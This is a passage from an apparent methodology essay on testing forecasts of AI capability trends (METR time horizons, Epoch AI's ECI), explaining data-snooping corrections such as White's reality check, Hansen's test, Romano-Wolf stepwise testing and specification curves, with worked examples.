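The first version concluded that the recent trend retrodicts the longer one well. The later version says instead that the recent trend may be faster, although the difference is within the margin of error.

If both lines passed through the same point when GPT-4 came out, then four years earlier, at the release of GPT-2, they would differ by a factor of 1.7 in the first version and 2.8 in the later one. Even the larger gap is fairly modest compared with the whole trend, which covers about a thousandfold increase.

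The check is useful evidence that SWAA didn't create the exponential growth, because AI models tested on entirely different tasks improved at a similar rate. The check could also have failed. On the same longer tasks, AI models from 2024 alone had a doubling time of about three months. Extending that rate back from GPT-4o's 9-minute horizon would give GPT-2 a horizon of less than a thousandth of a second.

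The check is much weaker evidence that the method can predict. The researchers had seen the recent trend before they wrote SWAA, and the general abilities of the old AI models were common knowledge. They also knew that starting in 2024 gave a very different answer from starting in 2023. The error margins were so wide that the check would have had trouble detecting anything but a large discrepancy. The two lines also share all the recent AI models, so some agreement between them is automatic.

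### The same AI models on different tasks

Kwa and colleagues also estimated time horizons from SWE-bench Verified. Horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark, compared with every 143 days (104 in the paper's first version) on METR's own tasks for AI models from 2024. The gap remains when the same AI models are used for both estimates. METR lists both horizons for six models released between November 2023 and December 2024, and lines fitted to those values have doubling times of 70 days on SWE-bench Verified and 155 days on METR's tasks.

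The choice between the two has a large effect on forecasts. A forecast that starts from the release of o1 in December 2024 and uses the rate on METR's tasks gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 3.6 hours in November 2025. Using the rate on SWE-bench Verified instead gives 28 hours. METR's first published estimate was 4 hours 49 minutes, so a tester who knows the outcome has an obvious reason to choose the rate on METR's tasks. Each rate strictly forecasts performance on its own kind of task, but SWE-bench Verified has only three tasks of more than four hours, so it could not have confirmed a 28-hour horizon.

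METR's explanation is that SWE-bench Verified understates how long its easiest problems take. The benchmark's annotators sorted problems into four time ranges, and METR converted each range into a single figure, which was 3.9 minutes for problems rated at less than 15 minutes. When METR timed people on four of these problems, they took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, a geometric mean of 33 minutes. On two problems in the range of one to four hours, people took 132 minutes on average, close to METR's figure of 120.

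Weak AI models solve mainly easy problems, so timing errors on those problems lower their horizons most. Claude 3 Opus has a horizon of 50 seconds on SWE-bench Verified and more than 6 minutes on METR's tasks. o1 has a longer horizon on SWE-bench Verified, at 51 minutes compared with 39 on METR's tasks. Understating the horizons of early models makes growth look too fast.

The explanation is plausible, but it is based on six problems. The annotators were also estimating times for an engineer who had already spent a few hours learning the code, which METR's testers had not done. METR would have had less reason to look for a timing error if the two doubling times had agreed, and researchers who check only the benchmarks that disagree with their main result will tend to find faults only in those.

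### The technologies that didn't get cheaper

Technology forecasters have faced the same problem with costs. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected yearly costs for 66 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to Japanese beer. At each past date, they forecast the logarithm of the cost τ years later as

ŷ_t+τ = y_t + μ̂τ

where μ̂ is the average yearly change over the previous five years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, far more than any AI backtest has.

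Farmer and Lafond made these forecasts for only 53 of the technologies. They were interested in technologies that improve, so they dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly (at the 10% level) over the full period, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol and cane sugar. The filter uses data from the held-out years, so a forecaster at the earlier dates could not have applied it. Many forecasters of the time, for example, would have listed nuclear power as a promising technology. According to Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

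To check whether their choice of data mattered, Farmer and Lafond recalculated the errors for 10,000 random selections of 26 of the 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecasting distance in the same way as before. But every selection came from the 53 that had passed the filter, so the check can't measure the effect of leaving out the other 13.

That effect may be small. Suppose a technology's yearly changes are independent, with a constant average and variance K². The forecast error is the sum of the next τ changes minus τ times the average of the last five. Its covariance with the sum of all the changes in the series is τK² − τK², or zero. Selecting technologies by how much their costs fell overall then doesn't favour those with small errors or with errors in one direction. (The significance test also depends on how much costs fluctuate, so the selection isn't entirely harmless.)

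This protection is lost if the average rate of change varies over time. Technologies whose progress stalled are then more likely to be among the 13 excluded, and the remaining ones make old trends look more durable than they were. Farmer and Lafond found that progress tended to be slower than forecast at the longest horizons, though the bias wasn't significant up to 11 years ahead. The bias would probably be larger with all 66 technologies.

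They could have avoided the problem by repeating the test for significant improvement at each forecast origin. The backtest would then have included nuclear power whenever its costs had recently been falling, along with any forecasts that failed when those costs rose again.

### Choosing benchmarks by rule

A tester can choose AI benchmarks in a similar way. Zhu studied whether benchmarks of economically useful work measure a separate ability, using a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. Before looking at any scores, Zhu decided to include only benchmarks on which at least 60 AI models had a score, and 13 of 14 candidates qualified. Zhu then excluded one more, the only one that uses images, because too few models had scores on both it and the others.

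Such a rule prevents a researcher from picking benchmarks based on their results, but the leaderboard's operator had already decided which 14 were worth running in 2026. In a backtest, the tester would have to start from all the benchmarks in use at each forecast origin, and should keep scoring forecasts on a benchmark after it saturates or loses its reputation. A forecast of 120% on a test with a maximum score of 100% is also an error.

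## What does White's reality check correct, and how?

White's 2000 reality check tests whether the best of many forecasts beats the reference forecast by more than luck alone would produce, given the number of forecasts compared.

The reality check estimates the effect of luck from the forecasts' errors, so the tester doesn't have to guess how correlated those errors are, which the best-of-n calculation required.

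### From forecast errors to a p-value

Suppose the tester has scored every specification, and the reference forecast, on the same n held-out dates. The score is a loss, such as the absolute or squared error, so lower is better. Write Lₖₜ for the loss of specification k on date t, and L₀ₜ for the loss of the reference forecast. The difference

dₖₜ = L₀ₜ − Lₖₜ

is positive when the specification beat the reference on that date. Its average over the n dates, d̄ₖ, is the specification's average advantage. The test statistic is the largest of these averages times the square root of n:

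V = max over k of √n · d̄ₖ

The typical error of an average over n dates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so multiplying the average by √n keeps the effect of luck about the same size however many dates there are.

The null hypothesis is that no specification has an expected advantage above zero. The tester can't rerun history to see how large V gets by luck when this is true, so White uses a bootstrap to make artificial histories. Each one consists of n dates drawn at random, with replacement, from the n real dates, so some real dates appear several times and others not at all.

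For each date drawn, the tester takes the losses of all the specifications together. Two curves that always miss in the same direction therefore also do so in the artificial histories, and they count as little more than one attempt in the test.

Drawing dates one at a time would break up runs of similar errors. If a curve is too low in one month, it will probably be too low in the next, and an artificial history without such runs makes luck look less powerful than it is. White therefore uses the **stationary bootstrap**, which Dimitris Politis and Joseph Romano published in 1994 and which draws runs of consecutive dates:

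1. Pick one of the n dates at random.
2. With probability q, pick the next date at random as well. Otherwise take the date that follows the previous one, going back to the first date after the last.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are n dates.

The average run is 1/q dates long, so a small q suits data with long-lasting dependence. Sullivan, Timmermann and White (1999), in *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap*, used runs averaging 10 trading days on daily share prices. Average run lengths of 2 and 100 days gave nearly the same p-values.

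The artificial histories don't yet satisfy the null hypothesis. If a specification beat the reference by 2 points on average in the real data, its advantage in the artificial histories will also average about 2 points. The tester has to subtract the real average from each artificial one, d̄*ₖ, before taking the maximum:

V* = max over k of √n · (d̄*ₖ − d̄ₖ)

This step, called recentring, gives every specification an average advantage of zero, so any advantage in an artificial history is due to luck. The p-value is the share of artificial histories in which V* is at least as large as V. Without recentring, the test would be useless, because an artificial average exceeds the real one about half the time. Sullivan and colleagues checked this on their own data and got 48.9%.

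The tester usually doesn't need to refit the curves for every artificial history. Romano and Wolf (2003) explain in *Stepwise Multiple Testing as Formalized Data Snooping* that White proved resampling the losses is enough under certain conditions. One way to meet those conditions is to keep the held-out period short compared with the data before it.

### An invented example with three specifications

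These are invented absolute errors, in ECI points, for a reference forecast and three specifications on five held-out dates:

| Date | Reference | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Average | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

Subtracting each specification's errors from the reference's gives the loss differences:

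| Date | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | 3 |
| 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 2 | 1 |

A had the largest average advantage, 8/5 or 1.6 points, so V is √5 × 1.6, or about 3.6. Every history here has five dates, so it is simpler to compare totals than averages, and the total to beat is 8.

If the errors on different dates are unrelated, q can be 1 and the tester draws each date separately. One possible draw is dates 2, 2, 4, 5 and 1. A's total is then 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, and subtracting its real total of 8 leaves −2. The same calculation gives 1 for B and −5 for C. The largest of the three is 1, so luck did not produce a lead of 8 in this resampled history.

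There are only 5⁵ = 3,125 equally likely draws, so a tester can check them all. A's recentred total is at least 8 in 81 of them. A tester who looks at A alone therefore gets a naive p-value of 81/3,125, or 2.6%, and A seems to beat the reference at the usual 5% level.

This ignores that A was the best of three. If B or C had been the lucky one, the tester would have reported that one instead. In 228 of the draws, at least one of the three recentred totals reaches 8, so the corrected p-value is 7.3%.

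The Bonferroni correction, the oldest correction for several tests, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. Here it gives 7.8%, close to the reality check's result because the three specifications rarely do well in the same draws. The two methods differ more when specifications are similar. If B and C were exact copies of A, the reality check would give 2.6% again, since copies add no chances of a lucky result, but the Bonferroni correction would still give 7.8%.

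### Nearly 8,000 trading rules

In 1992 the economists Brock, Lakonishok and LeBaron tested 26 rules for buying and selling shares based on past prices. They used daily values of the Dow Jones Industrial Average from 1897 to 1986. All 26 rules did better than holding cash. They knew that data snooping might explain this, but had no way to test the rules jointly.

Sullivan and colleagues applied the reality check to 7,846 rules, including the original 26. Some rules buy when the price rises above its average over the past few days or months. Others buy after it has risen by a certain percentage from a recent low, or when it leaves its recent range. The reference was again staying out of the market. The researchers made 500 artificial histories, so the smallest p-value they could distinguish from zero was 0.002.

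Each row of this table gives the rule that did best in that period, which nobody could have identified until the period was over:

| Market and period | Best rule's return per year | Naive p-value | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dow Jones, 1897–1986 | 18.7% | below 0.002 | below 0.002 |
| Dow Jones, 1987–1996 | 14.4% | 0.004 | 0.341 |
| S&P 500 futures, 1984–1996 | 9.4% | 0.042 | 0.908 |

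(The paper's introduction gives the second corrected value as nearly 12%, which doesn't match its results table.)

The correction changes the conclusion for the two later periods. The winning rule, which made only six trades in ten years, returned 14.4% a year, with a p-value of 0.004 before the correction. The best of 7,846 worthless rules would do at least as well about a third of the time, so this return is weak evidence that the rule works.

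The correction makes no visible difference for the first 90 years. The best rule up to 1986 was to buy when the Dow was above its five-day average and sell short when it was below. Its lead was far too large to be luck, even for the best of thousands of rules. But over the next ten years, the same rule earned only 2.8% a year, with an uncorrected p-value of 0.32.

Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the later decade may have been unusual, although leaving out the crash year of 1987 gives similar results. They find it more plausible that cheap computers and lower trading costs allowed investors to remove the pattern. If so, the rule did work at first and later stopped working. So even when the reality check shows that a forecast's past success wasn't luck, that success may not continue.

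Sullivan and colleagues also tested a strategy that someone could have followed at the time. Each day, it used whichever of the 7,846 rules had earned the most up to the day before. From 1897 to 1996 it returned 14.9% a year, while the best rule in hindsight, the five-day average, returned 17.2%. The 2.3-point gap is the benefit of knowing the best rule in advance. On S&P 500 futures, the strategy lost 5.5% a year, while the best rule in hindsight gained 9.4%.

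The number of rules is larger than the number of different things the researchers tried. Sullivan and colleagues used principal components analysis, a standard technique for counting the independent patterns in a set of returns. They found only 11 patterns of more than negligible size in the returns of the original 26 rules, and 196 in the returns of 500 rules, made up of the 26 and a random selection of the others.

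### When poor specifications hide a good one

Each specification that a tester adds is another chance to get a good result by luck, so the p-value cannot fall unless the new specification performs better than all the earlier ones. Sullivan and colleagues plotted this for 1915 to 1938 by adding their rules one by one. An early rule remained the best of the first 500, but its p-value rose from 0.01 to 0.097 as the others were added. When they added a better rule, the p-value fell below 0.002.

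This increase in the p-value is appropriate when the added specifications could plausibly have performed best, but the reality check also raises the p-value when they clearly could not have. Recentring sets every specification's average advantage to zero, even for one that did much worse than the reference, so a poor specification with erratic errors can produce very large values of V*.

Suppose the tester in the invented example also tried a fourth specification, D, with errors of 8, 11, 8, 12 and 6 points. Its average error is 9 points, nearly twice the reference's. Its loss differences are 0, −8, −2, −10 and 0, totalling −20. Recentring subtracts this total from D's total in each artificial history, so a total of −12 counts as a lucky lead of 8, even though D is still 12 points worse than the reference. With D on the list, V* reaches V in 883 of the 3,125 draws, and the p-value for A rises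 from 7.3% to 28%.

A's forecasts are as good as before, and D was never a serious rival. The flaw makes the test too cautious, so it doesn't make a lucky specification more likely to pass. But a researcher who lists every bad specification may fail to detect a real improvement.

Peter Hansen proposed two changes in *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005). The first is to standardise, by dividing each specification's average advantage by an estimate of its standard error. A lead of 8 points then counts for less if the specification's results fluctuate a lot. The test statistic becomes the largest value of

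√n · d̄ₖ / ωₖ

where ωₖ is the estimated standard deviation of √n · d̄ₖ.

The second change is to stop recentring specifications that are clearly worse than the reference. A specification keeps its poor average in the artificial histories if its standardised advantage is below −√(2 ln ln n), where n is the number of dates. For a hundred dates, this threshold is about −1.75. It moves further from zero as n grows, but slowly enough that a specification with a real disadvantage eventually falls below it.

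In the example, n is 5 and the threshold is −0.98. D's standardised advantage of −2.1 is below the threshold, so D keeps its average and can no longer reach a lead of 8 in any draw. This change alone brings the p-value back to 7.3%. Standardising alone lowers it to 6.2%, and making both changes gives 6.1%.

A tester could get a similar result by deleting D from the list, but would then be judging which specifications were hopeless after seeing how they performed. Hansen's rule replaces that judgment with a formula that the tester can fix beforehand.

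Hansen applied the test to forecasts of annual US inflation. He compared a large number of regressions with a random-walk forecast, which predicts that inflation will stay where it is. This forecast is notoriously hard to beat, but the test showed that it was inferior to the regressions. The best results came from regressions based on the Phillips curve, the relationship between inflation and unemployment or other measures of slack in the economy.

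### Finding every specification that beats the reference

The reality check tests only the best performer. Romano and Wolf illustrate this limitation with investment funds. White's test is enough for an economist who doubts that anyone can beat the stock market and wants to know whether any fund does, but a financial adviser recommending funds needs to know which ones do.

Testing every fund separately at the 5% level would produce many false winners. Romano and Wolf therefore limit the familywise error rate, the probability of declaring even one false winner. Their procedure works in steps:

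1. Make the artificial histories as before, and find the value that V* exceeds in only 5% of them.
2. Declare every specification whose √n · d̄ₖ is above this value to be better than the reference.
3. Remove those specifications, calculate a new threshold from the ones that remain, and test them again.
4. Stop when no further specification passes.

The threshold usually falls from one round to the next because fewer specifications remain that could win by luck. The procedure can therefore find good specifications that a single round would miss. With hundreds of candidates, the procedure may still be too strict, and Romano and Wolf mention that one could instead limit the expected share of false winners among the declared winners.

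In the invented example, only A passes at the 10% level. In the second round, B and C would each need a total advantage of 8 points, but B has 2 and C has 1.

Romano and Wolf tried the method on the 100 largest American stocks, using monthly returns from December 1992 to December 2002. For each stock, they estimated how much more it had returned than its sensitivity to the market would predict, and tested whether this excess was above zero. With a familywise error rate of 10%, they identified AOL Time Warner, Qualcomm and Dell in the first round, and added Oracle and Clear Channel in the second.

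Romano and Wolf also recommend standardising, as Hansen does. Without it, the stocks with the most volatile returns tend to have the largest apparent excess, so they consider the stocks in such a ranking not comparable. On the same data, the standardised version identified six stocks, of which only AOL Time Warner and Clear Channel were on the first list. In their simulations of data whose errors persisted over time, the unstandardised method produced false winners more often than intended, while the standardised one stayed close to the intended rate.

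### Comparing specifications without a reference

Sometimes there is no natural reference forecast, or the tester only wants to know which specifications the data can rule out. *The Model Confidence Set* (Hansen, Lunde and Nason, 2011) describes a method for these cases. It produces a set of specifications that contains the best one with a chosen probability, such as 95%, much as a confidence interval contains an unknown number.

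The method starts with the full list and tests whether all the specifications on it have the same expected loss. If the test rejects equal loss, the tester removes the worst specification and repeats the test on the rest until it no longer rejects. The remaining specifications form the set. *The Model Confidence Set package for R*, by Bernardi and Catania, presents software that does this for any measure of loss the user chooses.

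A large set means the data can't distinguish the candidates. Hansen and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the tester doesn't have to name a winner when the evidence is weak. Epoch AI's set of best-performing curves has a similar purpose.

The set contains the best of the specifications on the list, but every specification listed may be poor. A tester can check for this by adding a simple forecast, such as no change, to the list. If the simple forecast stays in the set, the data haven't shown that any of the more elaborate forecasts is better.

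### The tester has to list everything

All these tests correct for a search only if the tester reports every specification that was part of it. In the invented example, A's p-value depends on how much the tester admits to having tried:

| Specifications reported | p-value for A |
|---|---|
| A | 2.6% |
| A and C | 4.7% |
| A and B | 5.2% |
| A, B and C | 7.3% |

A tester who forgets B gets a significant result at the 5% level and can't tell from the errors in the table of A and C that anything is missing.

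The list is also incomplete if it omits alternatives that other people tried and rejected. Sullivan and colleagues point out that investors may have tried thousands of trading rules over the decades and forgotten most of the failures. If a researcher tests only the few well-known survivors, the p-value will be too low.

Sullivan and colleagues dealt with this by reconstructing the search. They collected the kinds of rules investors had used from textbooks and earlier studies. Few of these sources gave exact numbers, so they included a wide range of settings for each kind of rule. They also required that a rule had been in use for a substantial part of the period. An investor in 1920 could not have used a rule that depended on neural networks, for example, however well it did on the old prices.

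They acknowledge that their list may be incomplete, but argue that a missing rule matters only if it meets two conditions. It can't be much better than the best listed rule, because a much better rule would become the new winner and might well lower the p-value. Its returns also have to be largely unrelated to those of the listed rules, because a near copy adds almost no new chances of being lucky. A tester who can't remember every variant can therefore still get a reasonable correction by listing a broad range of different ones.

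The choice of data can also hide a search. Romano and Wolf picked their 100 stocks by market value in December 2002, at the end of the ten years they studied. Companies often become that large because their shares have done well, so the selection favoured stocks with high returns over those years. The test corrected for choosing among the 100 stocks, but not for first selecting them from the whole market. This does no harm when the aim is to illustrate the method, as theirs was, but the p-values are too low if read as evidence about the stocks.

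With forking paths, the tester has only one specification to report, and the corrected p-value is then the same as the naive one.

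## Do such corrections work on the short series of AI progress?

Such corrections mostly don't work on these series, because an AI backtest produces too few separate errors. Sullivan and colleagues tested their trading rules on 27,069 daily predictions, whereas the series in Epoch AI's April 2026 backtest contain at most four non-overlapping half-years.

The main studies of AI trends don't use the reality check or related tests, and no application of these tests to an AI trend is widely known. Epoch AI used its leave-one-out check instead. Kwa and colleagues left formally testing whether the slope changed in 2024 to future work.

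### Four half-years of errors

Epoch AI's main measure is the error over the six months after each forecast origin. If two origins are less than six months apart, their errors share some of the same outcomes. The number of separate errors therefore depends on how many half-years the scoring covers:

| Series | Scoring starts | Full half-years before the study | Distinct bootstrap samples |
|---|---|---|---|
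| METR's time horizon | January 2024 | 4 | 35 |
| ECI | June 2024 | 3 | 10 |
| Combined maths index | September 2024 | 3 | 10 |
| WeirdML V2 | January 2025 | 2 | 3 |

The last column shows the number of different artificial histories the bootstrap can make by drawing half-years one at a time. The order of the half-years doesn't affect the average, so n half-years give (2n − 1)! / (n! (n − 1)!) combinations, which is 35 for n = 4.

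The 35 combinations aren't equally likely. Only one of the 256 possible draws repeats a given half-year four times, but 12 contain a given half-year twice and two given others once. A tiny change in one error can therefore move the p-value by 12/256, or 4.7 percentage points, which is almost as large as the usual 5% threshold.

The p-value can also be absurdly small. The rough ECI backtest of the reasoning split compared a straight line with a forecast of no change at four origins. The no-change forecast had the smaller error each time, by 0.4, 3.5, 2.8 and 1.2 points, or 7.9 in total. Suppose a tester makes the straight line the reference, treats no change as the only specification, and ignores the overlap between the four periods. After recentring, an artificial history matches the real lead only if its original total is at least 15.8. The largest possible total is 14, from drawing 3.5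 four times, so the p-value is zero.

Such a result isn't rare. With one specification and four half-years, the p-value is zero whenever every difference is less than half the total. If the differences are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero, each of these four conditions holds with probability one half, and the conditions are independent because they define half-spaces at right angles. A worthless specification therefore gets a p-value of zero with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, so a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate above 6.25% even before any search.

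Tests that keep to their stated false-positive rate have the opposite problem. If neither forecast is better and luck is equally likely to favour either, a curve has a 1/16 chance of winning four half-years in a row. A test based only on this symmetry therefore can't produce a p-value below 6.25% with four half-years, however good the curve is, and needs at least five to get below 5%. With eight curves whose results are independent, the chance that at least one wins every time falls below 5% only after eight half-years, or four years. METR has already changed its tasks twice since March 2025, so the same series may not last that long.

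A t-test can reach the 5% level with four half-years if the tester assumes that the differences are normally distributed. The average lead then has to be at least 1.2 times the standard deviation of the half-yearly leads, or 2.7 times with a Bonferroni correction for eight curves. A curve whose true lead is half a standard deviation would pass the uncorrected test only about one time in five.

Power can be low on longer series too. *ForeComp* (2026), which describes software for comparing two forecasts, reports simulations of the Diebold-Mariano test. In one set, the test detected real differences less than 10% of the time with 25 forecasts and up to 89% of the time with 1,000. The simulated differences were evidently small, and the test would detect a much better curve more easily.

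The refinements of the reality check also depend on long series. Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, advises against the original version because poor specifications weaken it. His later rule sets aside clearly worse specifications, but with four dates its threshold is only −0.81 standard errors. A curve that is exactly as good as the reference falls below that by chance about one time in five. With two dates, as for WeirdML V2, the formula for the threshold requires the square root of a negative number.

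### More forecasts from the same months

A tester can get more errors by forecasting every month, but two neighbouring six-month errors then share five months. The Diebold-Mariano test allows for this when it estimates the variance of the average lead. For forecasts six months ahead, its standard estimate before dividing by the number of forecasts is

ω̂² = γ̂₀ + 2(γ̂₁ + γ̂₂ + γ̂₃ + γ̂₄ + γ̂₅)

where γ̂₀ is the variance of the monthly leads and γ̂ⱼ is the covariance between leads j months apart.

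On a short series, this variance estimate is often negative, which a true variance can't be. Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, simulated forecasts six steps ahead. The estimate was negative about 20% of the time with 16 forecasts and over 40% with eight. Diebold and Mariano had suggested treating a negative estimate as zero, which makes any lead, however small, count as significant in a two-sided test.

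Harvey and colleagues recommend a different estimate that is always positive. This gives the tester a usable result, but 16 monthly forecasts still cover fewer than four separate half-years.

The reality check avoids the formula by drawing runs of consecutive dates. The runs have to be long enough to preserve the overlap, so a short series contains only a few of them. Two of Epoch AI's four versions of the data have a value for every day, which makes this easy to miss, but those hundreds of values come from a dozen or so releases. A bootstrap with runs averaging ten days, as in the study of trading rules, would greatly overstate the evidence and give p-values that are far too small.

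Overlap also undermines the zero p-value in the ECI example. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, within six months of both the June and September origins, so it affects two of the four errors. The straight line fell behind during this period because reasoning models arrived, so all four leads partly reflect that one event.

Another difficulty is that seven of Epoch AI's curves contain the eighth, the straight line, as a special or limiting case. If the true trend is straight, the extra parameters usually make the more flexible curves forecast worse, so a test that uses the straight line as its reference is biased against them. Hubrich and West, in *Forecast Evaluation of Small Nested Model Sets*, propose two tests that adjust for this bias. In their simulations, both had more accurate false-positive rates than the reality check.

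All of these tests measure an average lead over the scoring period, which is a poor guide to the future if the process changes. Such a change is also hard to detect. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) reports that Giacomini and Rossi had shown that standard break tests sometimes detect a forecasting method's failure no more often than they raise a false alarm.

### Searches that nobody recorded

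A longer series wouldn't fix an incomplete list of the specifications tried. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) points out that corrections such as the reality check assume the researcher knows how many specifications were tried. In machine learning, the number is often unclear because researchers adapt each attempt to the results of earlier ones.

If Epoch AI applied the reality check to its eight curves, the test would correct only for the choice among those eight, not for the earlier work that had narrowed the options. Kwa and colleagues tried a linear and a hyperbolic curve on METR's horizons, and both fitted poorly. They also considered a double exponential and a curve that levels off, but decided against curves with more parameters because 12 AI models were too few to estimate them reliably. Epoch AI had also found a bend in the ECI before it compared the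 eight curves.

Kwa and colleagues report trying different task weights, measures of human skill and ways of scoring partial success. They also replaced release dates with estimated training dates and removed the RE-Bench tasks. The results were largely robust, and they say these checks helped them choose their method. Someone who now backtests METR's standard trend line benefits from that work, but will probably report trying only one specification.

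Suppose 28 equally worthless curves have independent scores, and a list includes only the best eight. A correction for eight curves sets the threshold for each at 0.64%, but the chance that at least one of the 28 passes is 16%, not the intended 5%. The excess would be smaller if the curves were similar.

Even a single reported p-value may need correcting if the researchers could have reported others. Kwa and colleagues report that o3 lies above the long-run trend, with a p-value of 0.006. This needs no correction if they had always planned to test the newest AI model. If they would have reported any of the 12 leading AI models that stood out as much, a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.07.

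Someone testing AI trends could reconstruct the search, as Sullivan and colleagues did for trading rules, by listing every curve that a forecaster might plausibly have used in 2023, including some that flatten. But with so few half-years of data, a longer list would make it even harder for a good curve to pass the test.

### Choosing again inside each window

The tester can rerun the selection rule at every forecast origin instead of correcting for the choice afterwards. Epoch AI does this for the break in its piecewise line. This approach needs no p-values, but short series cause problems for it too.

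A rule could pick, at each of the same four ECI origins, the forecast with the smallest average six-month error so far. The candidates are the straight line, no change and, once there are enough reasoning models to fit it, the reasoning line. The first error, from the origin of 20 June 2024, isn't complete until 20 December, three days after the third origin, so the rule has no past errors to compare at the first three origins and must use a default.

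By the last origin, 31 March 2025, two forecast errors are known. The rule chooses no change, which then misses by 3.8 points. The reasoning line would have missed by 0.8 points, but it had no completed forecasts by that date.

| Procedure | Average error (ECI points) |
|---|---|
| The rule, with the straight line as default | 7.6 |
| The rule, with no change as default | 6.0 |
| The best available forecast at each origin, picked in hindsight | 5.2 |

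The rule uses no later data, so either of the first two figures is fairer than the third. But the choice of default matters a lot, and a tester who has seen the results knows which one to prefer. Hindsight can also affect the menu, which here includes the reasoning line.

The same method can select other parts of the specification, such as the start date or the outlier rule. Each addition increases the number of candidate specifications, but not the number of past errors available for choosing among them.

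### Reporting every defensible choice

Psychologists have developed ways to show how much a result depends on the analyst's choices. Steegen, Tuerlinckx, Gelman and Vanpaemel proposed the **multiverse analysis** in 2016. The researcher repeats the analysis on every reasonable version of the data and reports all the results. Their main example was a study by Durante and colleagues that linked the menstrual cycle to voting. A **specification curve**, developed by Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, arranges the results from lowest to highest and shows the choices behind each one.

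Five of the small fits to METR's data make a simple specification curve. All of them forecast Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon in METR's January 2026 table is 320 minutes:

| AI models in the fit | Forecast (min) | Miss by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Two versions of GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | 200 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | 253 | 1.27 |
| GPT-4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 | 294 | 1.09 |
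| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3, GPT-5 | 504 | 1.58 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 | 830 | 2.6 |

A tester who reports only the third row claims an error of 9%. The geometric mean of the five misses is a factor of 1.55. (The two fits with GPT-5 had the advantage of a later forecast origin.)

METR has published much larger analyses of this kind. For their forecast of when AI models will reach a one-month horizon, Kwa and colleagues made 10,000 random changes to the data for each source of uncertainty and recalculated the date each time. They varied the tasks, the runs, the AI models and the human completion times. They also varied the method by changing the weights on tasks and the strength of a penalty on steep success curves.

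The resulting 80% interval was about two years wide, centred on mid-2029. Using only the trend from 2024 and 2025 moved about half the probability to 2027 or even late 2026, though they had little confidence in a trend based on seven leading AI models. They warned that the analysis leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between METR's tasks and real work, which account for most of their uncertainty.

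A robustness check can go out of date. In 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that the penalty hardly affected the trend. In March 2026 METR corrected the penalty as a modelling mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. By then the newest models were near the top of the task suite, where few tasks constrain the fit and the results depend more on assumptions.

METR's March 2026 note examines those assumptions by comparing the standard success curve with 11 alternatives, including curves that allow for occasional failures on very easy tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, the top performer at the time, 50% horizons from reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5, and 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Estimates for other AI models generally varied less.

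Much of this comes from how the standard curve is fitted. If an AI model fails a few tasks that take people only minutes, the whole curve becomes shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, and the suite has no tasks over 30 hours to constrain it beyond that length. When METR counted every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although its recorded performance had improved.

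The choice of tasks mattered even more. About 15% of the tasks are public, so AI models might have seen them in training. Leaving those tasks out reduced Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5 to 10%. The drop came almost entirely from removing the five RE-Bench tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the difference mainly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

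Either choice would be defensible in a backtest, but the errors differ greatly. A line through the five AI models from the first worked backtest puts Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at a horizon of about 7 hours. That forecast is too low by a factor of 1.7 if the tester scores it on all the tasks, and almost exactly right on only the private ones. The comparison is rough, because excluding the public tasks would also slightly change the horizons in the fit.

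METR also estimated the effect of errors in the human completion times. Combining that adjustment with private tasks and various success curves lowered the estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon to 5 to 6 hours. METR says that the adjustment is very uncertain, and that reasonable choices generally give estimates within its wide confidence intervals. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* criticised those intervals, and a METR researcher agreed in a reply that Opus 4.6's horizon was beyond what TH1.1 could measure accurately.

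### Why a spread is not a correction

Reporting results for a range of specifications shows how much they depend on the tester's choices and whether the headline figure is near the favourable end. Readers still can't tell from this range how good the best specification would have looked by luck alone.

Luck has a part C that all specifications share and a part Eᵢ specific to each, and differences between specifications come only from the Eᵢ. If a period happened to be easy to forecast, C lowers every specification's error. The specifications may then agree closely, and the result will look robust even though the next period could be much harder to forecast. METR's perturbations of tasks and runs capture some of the measurement error that AI models share, but they don't vary the history of AI development.

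The share of specifications that agree isn't a probability, because a tester could raise it by adding near copies of a favourite curve. Reporting the average error across a fixed list of curves removes the benefit of picking the best one in hindsight, but that average is the error to expect from a forecaster who chooses from the list at random. It may overstate the error for someone with a good reason to prefer one curve, and understate it if the list includes only curves that did well.

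Simonsohn and colleagues add a formal test that compares the whole specification curve with curves from artificial data with no real effect. This corrects for choosing among the listed specifications. For an AI backtest, however, the artificial data would have to come from the same few half-years, so the test would have much the same problems as the reality check.

### Limiting what the held-out data reveal

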